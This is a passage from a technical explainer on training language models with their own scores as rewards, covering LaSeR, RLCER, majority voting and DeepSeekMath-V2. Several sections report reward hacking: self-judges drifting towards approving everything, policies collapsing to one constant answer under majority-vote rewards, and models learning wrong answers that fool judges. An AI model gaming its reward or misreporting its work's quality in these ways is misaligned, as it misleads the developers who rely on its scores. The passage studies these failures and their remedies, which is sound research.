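The right-hand side is the self-score. The same rearrangement would work for the probability of the whole solution, but that involves a sum over tokens that grows with the solution's length, and wrong solutions tend to be longer. Using a single token avoids this source of bias.

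The reference model's part of the formula hardly varies. Over 300 problems with solutions, the logarithm of its probability for the reserved token averaged −23.11 with a standard deviation of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues replace it with a constant c = −23, so the self-score becomes

s = β_v [log π(z|x,y) − c]

An error of 0.04 shifts the score by only 0.004. The approximation is looser in the smallest model, OctoThinker-3B, where the standard deviation of 1.18 corresponds to 0.12 on the score. A 7-billion-parameter model was about as good at solving and judging with the constant as without it. Using the constant halves the computation needed for the score, because the solution no longer has to pass through the reference model.

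Reinforcement learning on verdicts is now unnecessary. The training simply fits the self-score to the outcome reward by minimising the weighted squared error

L = (1/n) Σ w (s − r_outcome)²

where n is the number of solutions in the batch. The weight w is n/(2n_right) for right solutions and n/(2n_wrong) for wrong ones, so each class has the same total weight. If 75% of the solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of 0.67 and each wrong one a weight of 2. This removes the advantage of approving everything. The combined objective adds L to the usual RLVR loss with a factor of 0.1.

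A perfect score of 1 requires log π = −13, a probability of about one in 440,000. The policy therefore practically never writes the token, and training it to fit the score barely changes its other predictions. Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training, which pushes the probability of the correct verdict towards 1, but this made the model noticeably worse at solving problems.

After 200 training steps spent fitting the score, they start using it as a reward too. The policy's advantage becomes

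A = (1 − τ)A_outcome + τA_self

with τ = 0.1, where A_self comes from applying the GRPO formula to the self-scores of the group. If their standard deviation is below 0.1, τ is zero for that group.

The cookie group shows the size of the effect. The log-probabilities here are invented, and the constants are the paper's:

| Rollouts | log π | Self-score | A_outcome | A_self | Mixed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
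| Three sound chains ending in 6 | −14 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.04 | +1.00 |
| One chain adding 4 and 2, ending in 6 | −18 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.24 | +0.88 |
| Two chains ending in 3 | −17 | 0.6 | −1.00 | +0.08 | −0.89 |
| Two chains ending in 24 and in one half | −22 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.53 | −1.05 |

With τ at 0.1, the self-score reduces the lucky chain's advantage by only 12%, so the outcome check still determines which chains become more likely. Meanwhile, minimising the squared error raises the lucky chain's score from 0.5 towards 1, because its answer is right.

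Yang and colleagues compared the method with plain GRPO on up to five sets of mathematics problems. They measured judging by an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy in judging its own correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its own incorrect ones, so a model that approves every solution scores zero.

| Starting model | Solving accuracy, GRPO | Solving accuracy, LaSeR | Judging F1, GRPO | Judging F1, LaSeR |
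|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

Judging improved greatly, though the GRPO models had to write verdicts without being trained to. A better comparison is with a separate judge that Yang and colleagues trained from the same starting model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, on 500,000 labelled solutions. It reached 78.9 on the LaSeR model's solutions, against 77.6 for the model's own score. The self-score is therefore slightly less accurate, but it takes much less computation because it needs at most one extra token per solution. It also reached 77.5 on solutions by another model, the GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B.

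The gains in solving are much smaller, at 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Without the mixed advantage, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.6 points lower, and for Qwen2.5-7B it fell slightly below plain GRPO's. The self-score therefore seems to help a little as a reward.

One likely reason is that F1 overstates how useful the score is within a group of solutions to the same problem. A judge can do well across a whole test by recognising which problems the model usually gets wrong. Within a single problem, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's self-score ranked a right solution above a wrong one 72% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Shorter solutions also tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.42 between score and length. Length is a reasonable clue to whether an answer is right, but rewarding a score that favours short solutions may also reward trivial ones such as "4 + 2 = 6".

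Outside mathematics, the score was less reliable. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on general questions, it ranked the right solution higher only 61% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 58% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mixing the score into the advantage made the model worse at solving problems, so Yang and colleagues left that step out. The labels may be part of the reason, since they came from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge instead of a fixed rule. Even in mathematics, training collapsed within about 60 steps when the self-score replaced the outcome reward for solutions.

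### Criteria that the policy writes

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the policy write down what makes a chain good, which a verdict or a one-token score doesn't specify. Their method, RLCER, uses the same model with two prompts. With the first, the model solves the problem. With the second, it reads the problem and one of its chains and writes 5 to 15 criteria for grading chains. Each criterion is worth 1 to 5 points for a merit or −1 to −5 for a flaw.

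One example problem is to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 that consist of four consecutive digits. The policy answered 131 instead of 149. Its criteria included a 3-point merit for avoiding redundant recounting and a 2-point penalty for listing cases by hand instead of using a formula.

A separate model then decides which chains meet which criteria. For each criterion, this produces a list of ones and zeros across the eight rollouts, and the outcome check produces another such list for the answers. The criterion counts only if the two lists have a correlation above 0.2. It must also distinguish between chains, so a criterion that all eight meet, or none, is dropped. The rubric reward for a chain is

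r_rubric = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

where S is the sum of the points for the valid criteria that the chain meets, and S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest sums possible. The solver's total reward is r_rubric plus 1 for a right answer or minus 1 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −1 and 0.

The policy also earns a reward for writing useful criteria:

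r_criteria = (number of valid criteria / number of criteria) + r_format

Here r_format is 1 if the output has the required format. When this reward left out the share of valid criteria, the criteria became too easy to meet, and the solver's rubric reward rose during training while the criteria's correlation with right answers stayed flat. Including the share raised the correlation and made the rubric reward harder to earn.

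In the problem about Beth's cookies, the three sound chains and the chain that ends in 24 all meet the criterion "finds the total of 96 cookies before dividing". The criterion's correlation with right answers is 0.5, so it counts under the validity rule. If it is the only criterion, the sound chains earn 2 and the lucky chain earns 1, whereas the outcome check alone would score them equally.

The criterion "does not add batches to dozens" identifies the lucky chain's mistake exactly. Only the lucky chain fails it, and that chain has the right answer, so the correlation is −0.38 and the rule discards the criterion. On other problems, the rule will usually keep a criterion against a flaw that often leads to wrong answers, but it will never keep one against a flaw that reliably leads to right answers.

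The test is also lenient. With four right rollouts out of eight, a criterion passes whenever more right chains than wrong ones meet it. An irrelevant criterion that each chain had a 50% chance of meeting would pass 36% of the time. For comparison, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.28, over 100 solutions instead of eight, for bonus criteria that 12.5% of right solutions and no wrong ones met. When all eight rollouts are right, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can pass, so RLCER adds no signal in these groups, where the outcome check gives none either.

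Sheng and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tested them on three mathematics sets and four science and general-knowledge sets. Their method averaged 42.9% accuracy across the seven sets with the smaller model, compared with 42.1% for RLVR, and 48.3% with the larger model, compared with 46.9%. With the larger model, it scored higher than RLVR on six of the seven sets, including the 2024 AIME (37.5% against 34.8%), but lower on medical questions (36.5% against 38.3%).

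Sheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the rubric reward alone. Accuracy on two mathematics competitions improved over the run. With random rewards between 0 and 1, it did not improve and dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. They conclude that the criteria provide a meaningful signal even without outcome rewards. However, the answer key still determines which criteria count, through the validity test. Even coin flips would favour right answers on average if training kept only the sets of flips in which heads fell more often on the right rollouts. The experiment therefore does not separate the value of the criteria from the information about answers that enters through the test. A fairer control would pass random criteria through the same test.

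The policy also does only part of the scoring. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model checks whether a chain meets each criterion, and it was trained to imitate the judgements of Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a stronger model from ByteDance. Doubao also supplied 40,000 examples of solutions and criteria for the policy to imitate before reinforcement learning began. RLCER therefore depends on a stronger model, although it needs no human labels for the chains.

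Freezing the judge stops the policy from raising its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, a risk that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) identifies when the policy's own parameters do the scoring. The policy can still learn to satisfy the criteria without reasoning better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised a model's coverage score by 5.5 points and lowered its score on physicians' criteria by 28.1 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss only 8.2. RLCER's validity rule offers some protection, since a criterion stops counting once wrong chains meet it as often as right ones.

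RLCER takes the most compute of the three designs. There is one set of criteria for each of the eight chains, and the frozen model has to compare every set with every chain, which makes 64 comparisons per problem. Sheng and colleagues also use PPO, which takes more compute than GRPO. They chose it because GRPO needs groups of outputs for the same prompt, and each request for criteria contains a different chain.

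### What a self-score can add to the outcome check

A self-score that predicted the outcome check perfectly would be useful when there is no answer key, but it would add nothing to training that already uses the check. In LaSeR, every s would equal r_outcome, so A_self and the mixed advantage would both equal A_outcome. A chain that reached the right answer by luck would still get full marks from both. A self-score fitted to right answers can improve on the check only where the two disagree, and only if those disagreements reflect the quality of the chain.

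Scores trained on whether the answer is right might still reflect whether the reasoning is sound. Expected squared error is lowest when the score equals the probability that a solution of that kind is right. Suppose a policy can tell sound chains from unsound ones but can't check the answer independently. On the hard problem in Wen and colleagues' analysis, sound chains succeed 95% of the time and unsound ones 20%, so the policy's best scores are 0.95 and 0.2. An unsound chain that reached the right answer by luck would therefore score 0.2. If the policy gave a written verdict instead, it would also do well to reject unsound chains, since most of them fail.

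If the policy recognises the right answer, perhaps because it has memorised it, the best score for it to give is 1, whether the chain is sound or reached the answer by luck. Training it to judge then teaches it to check answers, which the outcome check already does better. The LaSeR results do not show whether the models learned to judge reasoning or only to check answers, because Yang and colleagues compared the scores with answers and not with human assessments of the chains. Grading the chains that reached right answers and checking whether the unsound ones score lower would settle this.

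Another way is to use information that the outcome check does not provide. The reward for causal importance does this by measuring whether the answer depends on the chain. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the policy's judgement, for programming tasks in which an agent searches a code base, edits it and runs tests. The policy compares only pairs of its own attempts at the same task that had the same test result. It chooses the better attempt and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. A statistical model uses these preferences to rank the attempts, and the ranking determines a small bonus or penalty.

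In the main experiments, this adjustment applied only to failed attempts and was at most 0.15 in either direction, so a passing attempt always received a higher reward than a failing one. When all attempts fail, GRPO can now favour one that found the right file. After 400 training steps, the average success rate of Qwen3-14B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 34.7%, against 32.1% with test results alone. Random adjustments of the same size did not produce this gain, which is evidence that the policy's preferences contain real information. However, the policy forms these preferences with the help of a reference solution, which it does not see when solving.

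Wu and colleagues also tried ranking the successful attempts, where a judge could in principle tell sound reasoning from luck. Adjusting both successful and failed attempts did no better than adjusting only the failed ones.

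## How far can a model improve on its own scores alone?

Written verdicts, one-token scores and self-written criteria all need an answer key during training, but self-scoring is most appealing for problems without one. A model can improve on those problems only if its judgement of a solution contains information that its attempt to write one did not. The usual reason to expect this is that checking a solution is easier than finding it.

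### Is checking easier than finding?

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them takes seconds. Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, describes many such problems. No known method for solving the problems it calls NP-hard stays fast as they grow, but a proposed solution to many of them is quick to check.

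*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to a model's own probabilities. Finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Even the most probable long response may have a tiny probability, so a model can rate a response above all others and still hardly ever write it.

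The theory shows that a fast check exists, but a model that checks its own solutions must also have learned that check. It must also make different mistakes when checking than when solving. Factoring can be checked by multiplication, which is a different task, but the obvious way to check an answer about Beth's cookies is to redo the calculation, which may repeat the same misreading. And a judge can only choose among the solutions it is given, so some of them have to be right. Whether a particular model judges better than it solves has to be tested.

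### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap formally. Let f(y|x) be the probability that a model writes the response y to the problem x, and let u(x, y) be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's expected accuracy is then J(f) = E[u(x, y)]. A judge g scores each response, and a function w turns the score into a weight. When the judge simply filters, w is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. Reweighting gives a new distribution:

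f_w(y|x) = f(y|x) · w(x, y) / Σ f(y′|x) · w(x, y′)

where the sum runs over all responses y′. The gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In self-scoring, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem, and three are right. It then judges them itself, accepting two of the three right solutions and two of the seven wrong ones. Half of the accepted solutions are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 30% to 50%. The model judged only seven of the ten solutions correctly, the same number as if it had rejected them all. Filtering still works because the model accepts a larger share of the right solutions than of the wrong ones.

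If a share p of the solutions is right, and the judge accepts right ones with probability t and wrong ones with probability b (its false positive rate), then

gap = p(1 − p)(t − b) / (pt + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.3, t = 2/3 and b = 2/7, this gives 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2, as above. The gap is positive only if t is greater than b. A judge that accepts everything has a gap of zero. A judge that shares the solver's misreading might accept five of the seven wrong solutions and one of the three right ones. Filtering would then lower accuracy from 30% to 17%.

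Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible and averages the results. Here it is 20/70, or 0.29. This makes strong and weak models easier to compare, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Its few remaining errors are also probably subtle.

### How the gap varies with size and task

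Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 responses per problem and judged each one once. On the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, the weakest models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models always had a positive gap if they reasoned before judging. When the researchers instead used the probability of the word "Correct" as the score, the gap sometimes vanished even at 32 billion parameters.

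Under the better judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. Tests that paired different models explain the difference. A larger judge widened the gap, but a larger solver narrowed it because its errors were harder to spot. The gains were also fairly small. For Qwen-2 72B, each of three judging methods gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and accepting only responses that passed all three raised it to 3.7.

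The task mattered more than the theory would suggest. These are results for Qwen-2 models on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles and on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions:

| Model size | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

On sudoku, only models of about 70 billion parameters benefited from scoring their own answers. Sudoku should be an ideal case for this method, because solving it is NP-hard in general, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining contains many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku grids. That would explain why smaller models could judge arithmetic but not sudoku, even though sudoku is easier to check in principle.

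For trivia, they expected no gap, since a model either knows the answer or doesn't. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to judge statements of a fact before they could produce the answer themselves. The gap usually closed with more training. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the ability to produce the answer faded faster than the ability to recognise it.

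The same stage appears in much larger models when their training data covers a fact only moderately well. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013, but when judging scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If these rates applied to its own guesses, 87% of the guesses it accepted would be right.

These results probably don't apply to a model judging its own guesses, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model's own wrong guesses are ones it already finds likely. The near-zero gaps on trivia came from models judging their own answers. Even with supplied answers, models were worse at judging plausible errors. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given chart position a week earlier or later. And when Davidson and colleagues retrained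 their smaller models with a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one too. The study is good evidence that recognition comes before recall, but only indirect evidence that a model can use recognition to correct itself.

### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues then repeated the filtering in rounds, each time fine-tuning the model on the responses it had accepted. In Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size.

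The ten solutions show how this can happen. If the judge's errors were random, each round would multiply the odds of a right solution by t/b, or 7/3, and accuracy would rise from 30% to 50%, then 70%, then 84%. But a judge tends to repeat its errors. If it accepts the same two wrong solutions every time, the second round removes nothing and accuracy stays at 50%, because the model has already learned to write what the judge accepts.

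Over the rounds of the loop, the chance of getting at least one right answer rose for a few attempts but fell for many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge fails to recognise rare right answers, so training removes them. They also found that part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came from learning to present answers in the expected format, which is unrelated to judging.

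Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for this kind of training, which moves probability towards responses that the model already rates highly. The responses and the ratings both come from the model, so no outside information enters. Processing the existing information can't create more, according to a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. But the model can still become more accurate. For example, a model that used to need 50 attempts and a judge to find a good response may now write one on the first attempt.

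Their analysis uses a very simple self-score, the logarithm of the probability that the original model π_base gives to the whole response. With the same kind of KL penalty as in LaSeR's derivation, weighted by β, the best policy satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a problem has only three possible responses, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Sharpening raises the probability of the most probable response whether it is right or wrong, so it improves accuracy only where that response tends to be right. This was often the case in experiments with seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses frequently beat the usual method of taking the most probable token at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved the models.

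Sharpening by fine-tuning also requires the original model to be likely enough to produce good responses that some appear among the samples, a condition Huang and colleagues call coverage. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores unusual responses. Exploration helps the model find responses it rates highly, but it does not make the ratings more accurate.

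### Rewarding the most common answer

In this theory, the scores come from the original model and stay fixed, but in much reinforcement learning without answer keys, the model being trained also produces the scores, so they change as it trains.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes as the score. The policy generates 32 rollouts per problem, and each rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. In the example of Beth's cookies, four of the eight rollouts give the correct answer, 6, and two give 3, so the vote produces the same rewards as the outcome check. If 3 were the most common answer, the vote would reward the rollouts that answered 3 and penalise those that answered 6.

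At first this worked well. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. Accuracy peaked at about twice the starting model's. With two of the training sets, it essentially matched the peak reached with real answers. With the third, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy reached with real answers. Some of this gain may not depend on the votes being right, since even random rewards have improved models of this family.

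On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving when the model was trained with real answers. The same happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data. Just as accuracy fell, the policy's reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. Its responses became strings of almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

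Giving the same answer to every problem is optimal under a majority-vote reward. If the policy always answers 7, all 32 rollouts agree, so 7 is the majority answer and every rollout earns the full reward. A policy that solves 80% of problems but whose rollouts sometimes differ earns less. Once all rollouts agree, the vote also stops providing a training signal. If answers were checked for correctness instead, a constant answer would earn almost nothing.

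Shafayat and colleagues note that developers can keep the gains by stopping training when performance peaks, which they can detect with a small set of problems with known answers. But the process then no longer relies on the model's own scores alone.

Majority voting did worse in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and averaged its results over six test sets. Training with majority voting raised pass@1 only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while training with real answers raised it to 45.6%. With voting, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 63.3% to 51.3%, so the model could no longer find many solutions that it had been able to find before.

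Self-scores that don't rely on votes or verdicts can also have loopholes. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward responses with small gradients, meaning that training on them would change the model little. The gradient shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the response's length, and without a correction for this, the policy wrote ever longer responses and its accuracy collapsed. With the correction, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on three mathematics sets, compared with 67.1% when trained with real answers. But before training, the model scored only 43% on GSM8K, far below the 68% scored by the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from presenting answers properly, which training can teach without any information about which answers are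 right.

### Lenient judges and convincing errors

When a model's own verdicts are its reward, the reward can rise without the model getting better at solving problems, either because it judges more leniently or because its errors become more convincing.

*Soft-SVeRL* shows how a judge can become lenient. The paper trains a model to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. Another model turns each instruction into a checklist, and the model being trained judges its own response item by item. The more items it accepts, the higher its reward. In a first run without safeguards, a 7-billion-parameter model drifted towards accepting every item, and its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

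The paper gives two reasons for this. The policy and its judge share biases, so the judge tends to be overconfident about the responses the policy is most likely to write. They also share weights, so an update that makes the judge more lenient raises the measured reward as effectively as one that improves the responses.

To remedy this, the policy judges each item more than once, which reduces random errors. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses where its repeated verdicts were fairly consistent. Finally, a penalty lowers the probability of "yes" on items that received at least one favourable verdict when the response as a whole had failed.

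With labelled examples, three verdicts per item and a mild penalty, the score reached 75.6% after 100 steps. Adding the policy's own recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts instead of three raised it to 77.0%. The total gain of 3.1 points is small, and the differences between these versions could be due to chance on a test of 541 prompts. A larger external judge, GPT-OSS-20B, brought the same starting model to 82.4% after 200 steps.

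Another run used the starting model as a separate, fixed judge. The policy finished at 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. Keeping the judge fixed prevented the collapse, but its verdicts were not good enough to improve the policy. The successful version had labelled examples, so its gain is not evidence that the model could have improved on its own scores alone.

A policy can also learn to write errors that a fixed judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, using the model's own verdicts to decide which of its answers to prefer. The policy had to answer in a format that suppresses reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the real answers, which were not used in training, stayed at about 20%.

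To separate the two effects, Zhou had the original judge score the wrong answers from before and after training. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% although its weights had not changed, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The rate also rose for other judges, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Even a panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, the inflation did not occur and accuracy rose slightly.

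The possible inflation depends on how many errors the policy makes. With accuracy p, the judge accepts a share pt + (1 − p)b of all answers. Subtracting the share that are right gives

inflation = (1 − p)b − p(1 − t)

which can never exceed 1 − p. At an accuracy of 20%, up to 80 points of inflation are possible, and Zhou measured 74. When the policy could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was about 84% and the inflation only 9 points. The dramatic result therefore comes from an artificially handicapped solver. But a policy working on problems that are too hard for it is in a similar position, and those are the problems on which developers would most like it to improve.

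### What keeps a self-score informative

A self-score remains useful for longer if the judge loses reward for approving wrong answers. Whether the judge's weights change then matters less. Li and colleagues show this with a method that uses both votes among rollouts and the judge's verdicts. If at least 60% of the rollouts agree on an answer, that answer becomes the training label for both the solver and the judge. If fewer than 40% agree, the judge examines up to five candidate answers, and the most common one it accepts becomes the label. Between those thresholds, the most common answer becomes the label and the judge is not used.

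This division follows from where the judge helped. On problems with little agreement, the judge chose the right label more often than the vote did, by up to about five points. Its advantage was close to zero at medium agreement and disappeared at high agreement, where the vote was already reliable.

Li and colleagues compared a frozen judge with one that kept learning alongside the solver, again using Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 AIME, the solver trained with the frozen judge had a pass@1 of 9.8% and a 28.8% chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts. With the updated judge, these figures were 18.2% and 47.0%. As the solver changed, the frozen judge's error rate rose above 35%, while the updated judge's fell. The AIME has few problems, but the solver trained with the updated judge also did better on the other four test sets.

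Updating the judge was disastrous in Soft-SVeRL's first run but not in Li and colleagues' method, probably because the judges learn from different signals. In the Soft-SVeRL run, approving more items raised the reward. In Li and colleagues' method, the judge is rewarded for agreeing with a label and penalized more for wrongly accepting an answer than for wrongly rejecting one. It is also instructed to substitute the proposed answer back into the problem and look for a contradiction, which can be a different calculation from solving the problem. The labels still come from the model itself, and about 30% were wrong even late in training. A confident shared mistake would therefore train both solver and judge in the wrong direction. The full method averaged 42.5% over the six test sets, well above voting alone and three points below training with real answers. Part of that gain comes from a separate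 reward for varied response lengths.

Zhou reduces false positives by having the judge commit to its own answer before it considers the proposed one. This lowered the false positive rate from 72% to 1%, whereas just telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. Training with these verdicts as the reward kept the false positive rate at zero.

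However, the judge was far better than the policy at solving these problems, presumably because only the judge could reason. If both reasoned equally well, comparing the proposed answer with a newly derived one would be much like a vote between two rollouts. It would share the main weakness of voting, which can't detect errors the model makes consistently.

Different models are less likely to share an error. In Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters answer each problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last response serves as the reference for the others. Average accuracy on three mathematics sets rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, although the gains levelled off over repeated passes. The models had no answer key, but each received information from the other two, which a single model training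 on its own scores doesn't have. The method's weighting may not explain the gains, because it trains a model hardest on its own response when that response does least to predict the final answer, which could reinforce mistakes. The gains may come mostly from training the last model on the pooled answer, with the model that goes last changing between passes.

Developers have to test any score, whatever its source, on what the model being trained currently writes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to argue about moral questions, using the model's own judgements as the reward. The model became more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve. On arguments written by people, the judge's overall preference agreed most often with its preference for rhetoric, but on the model's own arguments it agreed with that preference least. A test on human writing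 would therefore have identified the wrong weakness.

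## How can a judge be trained to find the error and not only guess the verdict?

Most of the training methods so far reward a judge for its verdict and ignore its critique. Suppose a judge reads one of the chains that end in 3 cookies each and rejects it, claiming that 48 / 16 is not 3. The judge is right to reject the chain, but the division is correct. The actual mistake was counting each batch as one dozen. The judge still earns the full reward, and the update makes both the verdict and the false objection more likely.

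Language models often reach the right verdict on a solution but give a wrong critique of it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems, and experts marked the errors in each. Eleven models then judged the proofs. On average, they rejected 57% of the invalid proofs, but only 45% with a critique that matched the experts' analysis. About one in five correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete reason. In one case from another study, Qwen3-8B judged a solution that gave the answer as 54 instead of 48. It returned the verdict "incorrect", then calculated 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the answer was right.

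A false critique does little harm if the verdict is only used to filter solutions. But if the solver revises its work in response, it may try to fix a step that was already correct. Proofs often have no final answer to check, so rewarding them requires a judge that can follow the argument. Machine-checked formal proofs remove this requirement where they exist, but *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that formalising research proofs still takes considerable resources.

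### A second judge for the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge for proofs in ordinary language. They took 17,503 proof problems from a website for competition mathematics and had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The judge reads a proof, lists the errors it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the judge earns

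R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided its output has the required format.

As with plain verdicts of right or wrong, a judge can earn much of this reward without reading the proofs closely. It can give 0 to every proof of a hard problem. It would have to name an error each time, but it could invent one.

The remedy is what Shao and colleagues call meta-verification. A second judge reads the first judge's critique and decides whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of critiques to train this second judge, and its grade, R_meta, then became a factor in the first judge's reward:

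R_judge = R_format · R_score · R_meta

The reward multiplies its terms, so a correct score based entirely on an invented error now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Adding the terms would still reward the lucky guess.

The average quality of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the second judge assigned these quality grades, and the first judge was trained to raise them. Some of the rise could come from critiques becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate, as the answers did in Zhou's experiment. Expert grades of critiques from before and after training would be better evidence.

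Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using a 35-billion-parameter model and 94 held-out proofs. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of invalid proofs the model rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%. Rewarding the critique too raised it to 72.1%, so better reasons seem to have led to better verdicts. But the difference between the two runs is fewer than five proofs, and both trained judges also rejected more valid proofs than the starting model did.

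Some critiques can be scored without a second judge. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), the judge looks for errors in images and marks the faulty region with a box. A fixed rule rewards the judge if the box overlaps enough with the region that is actually wrong. Errors in proofs are harder to locate this way. Kong and colleagues had their experts annotate whole proofs because the first error is often not the one that breaks the argument.

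### Rewarding the solver for admitting its errors

After training the judge, Shao and colleagues used its scores to reward a solver. They noticed that when the solver wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The solver could, however, use the judge's critiques to improve a proof.

They therefore made self-assessment part of the solver's reward. The solver writes a proof, then an analysis Z that ends in its own score s′. The judge scores the proof as s, and meta-verification grades the analysis. The total reward is

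R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta(Z)

If the format is right and the analysis gets full marks for quality, the possible rewards include:

| Judge's score for the proof | Solver's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The solver receives some reward for admitting a fatal flaw, but much more for a correct proof, so its best strategy is to find and fix the flaw before finishing the response. The reward also avoids the bias towards approval in Pan and colleagues' single-pass method, because claiming success has a higher expected reward than admitting failure only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. However, the solver is still learning to predict the judge's score, and the judge can be wrong.

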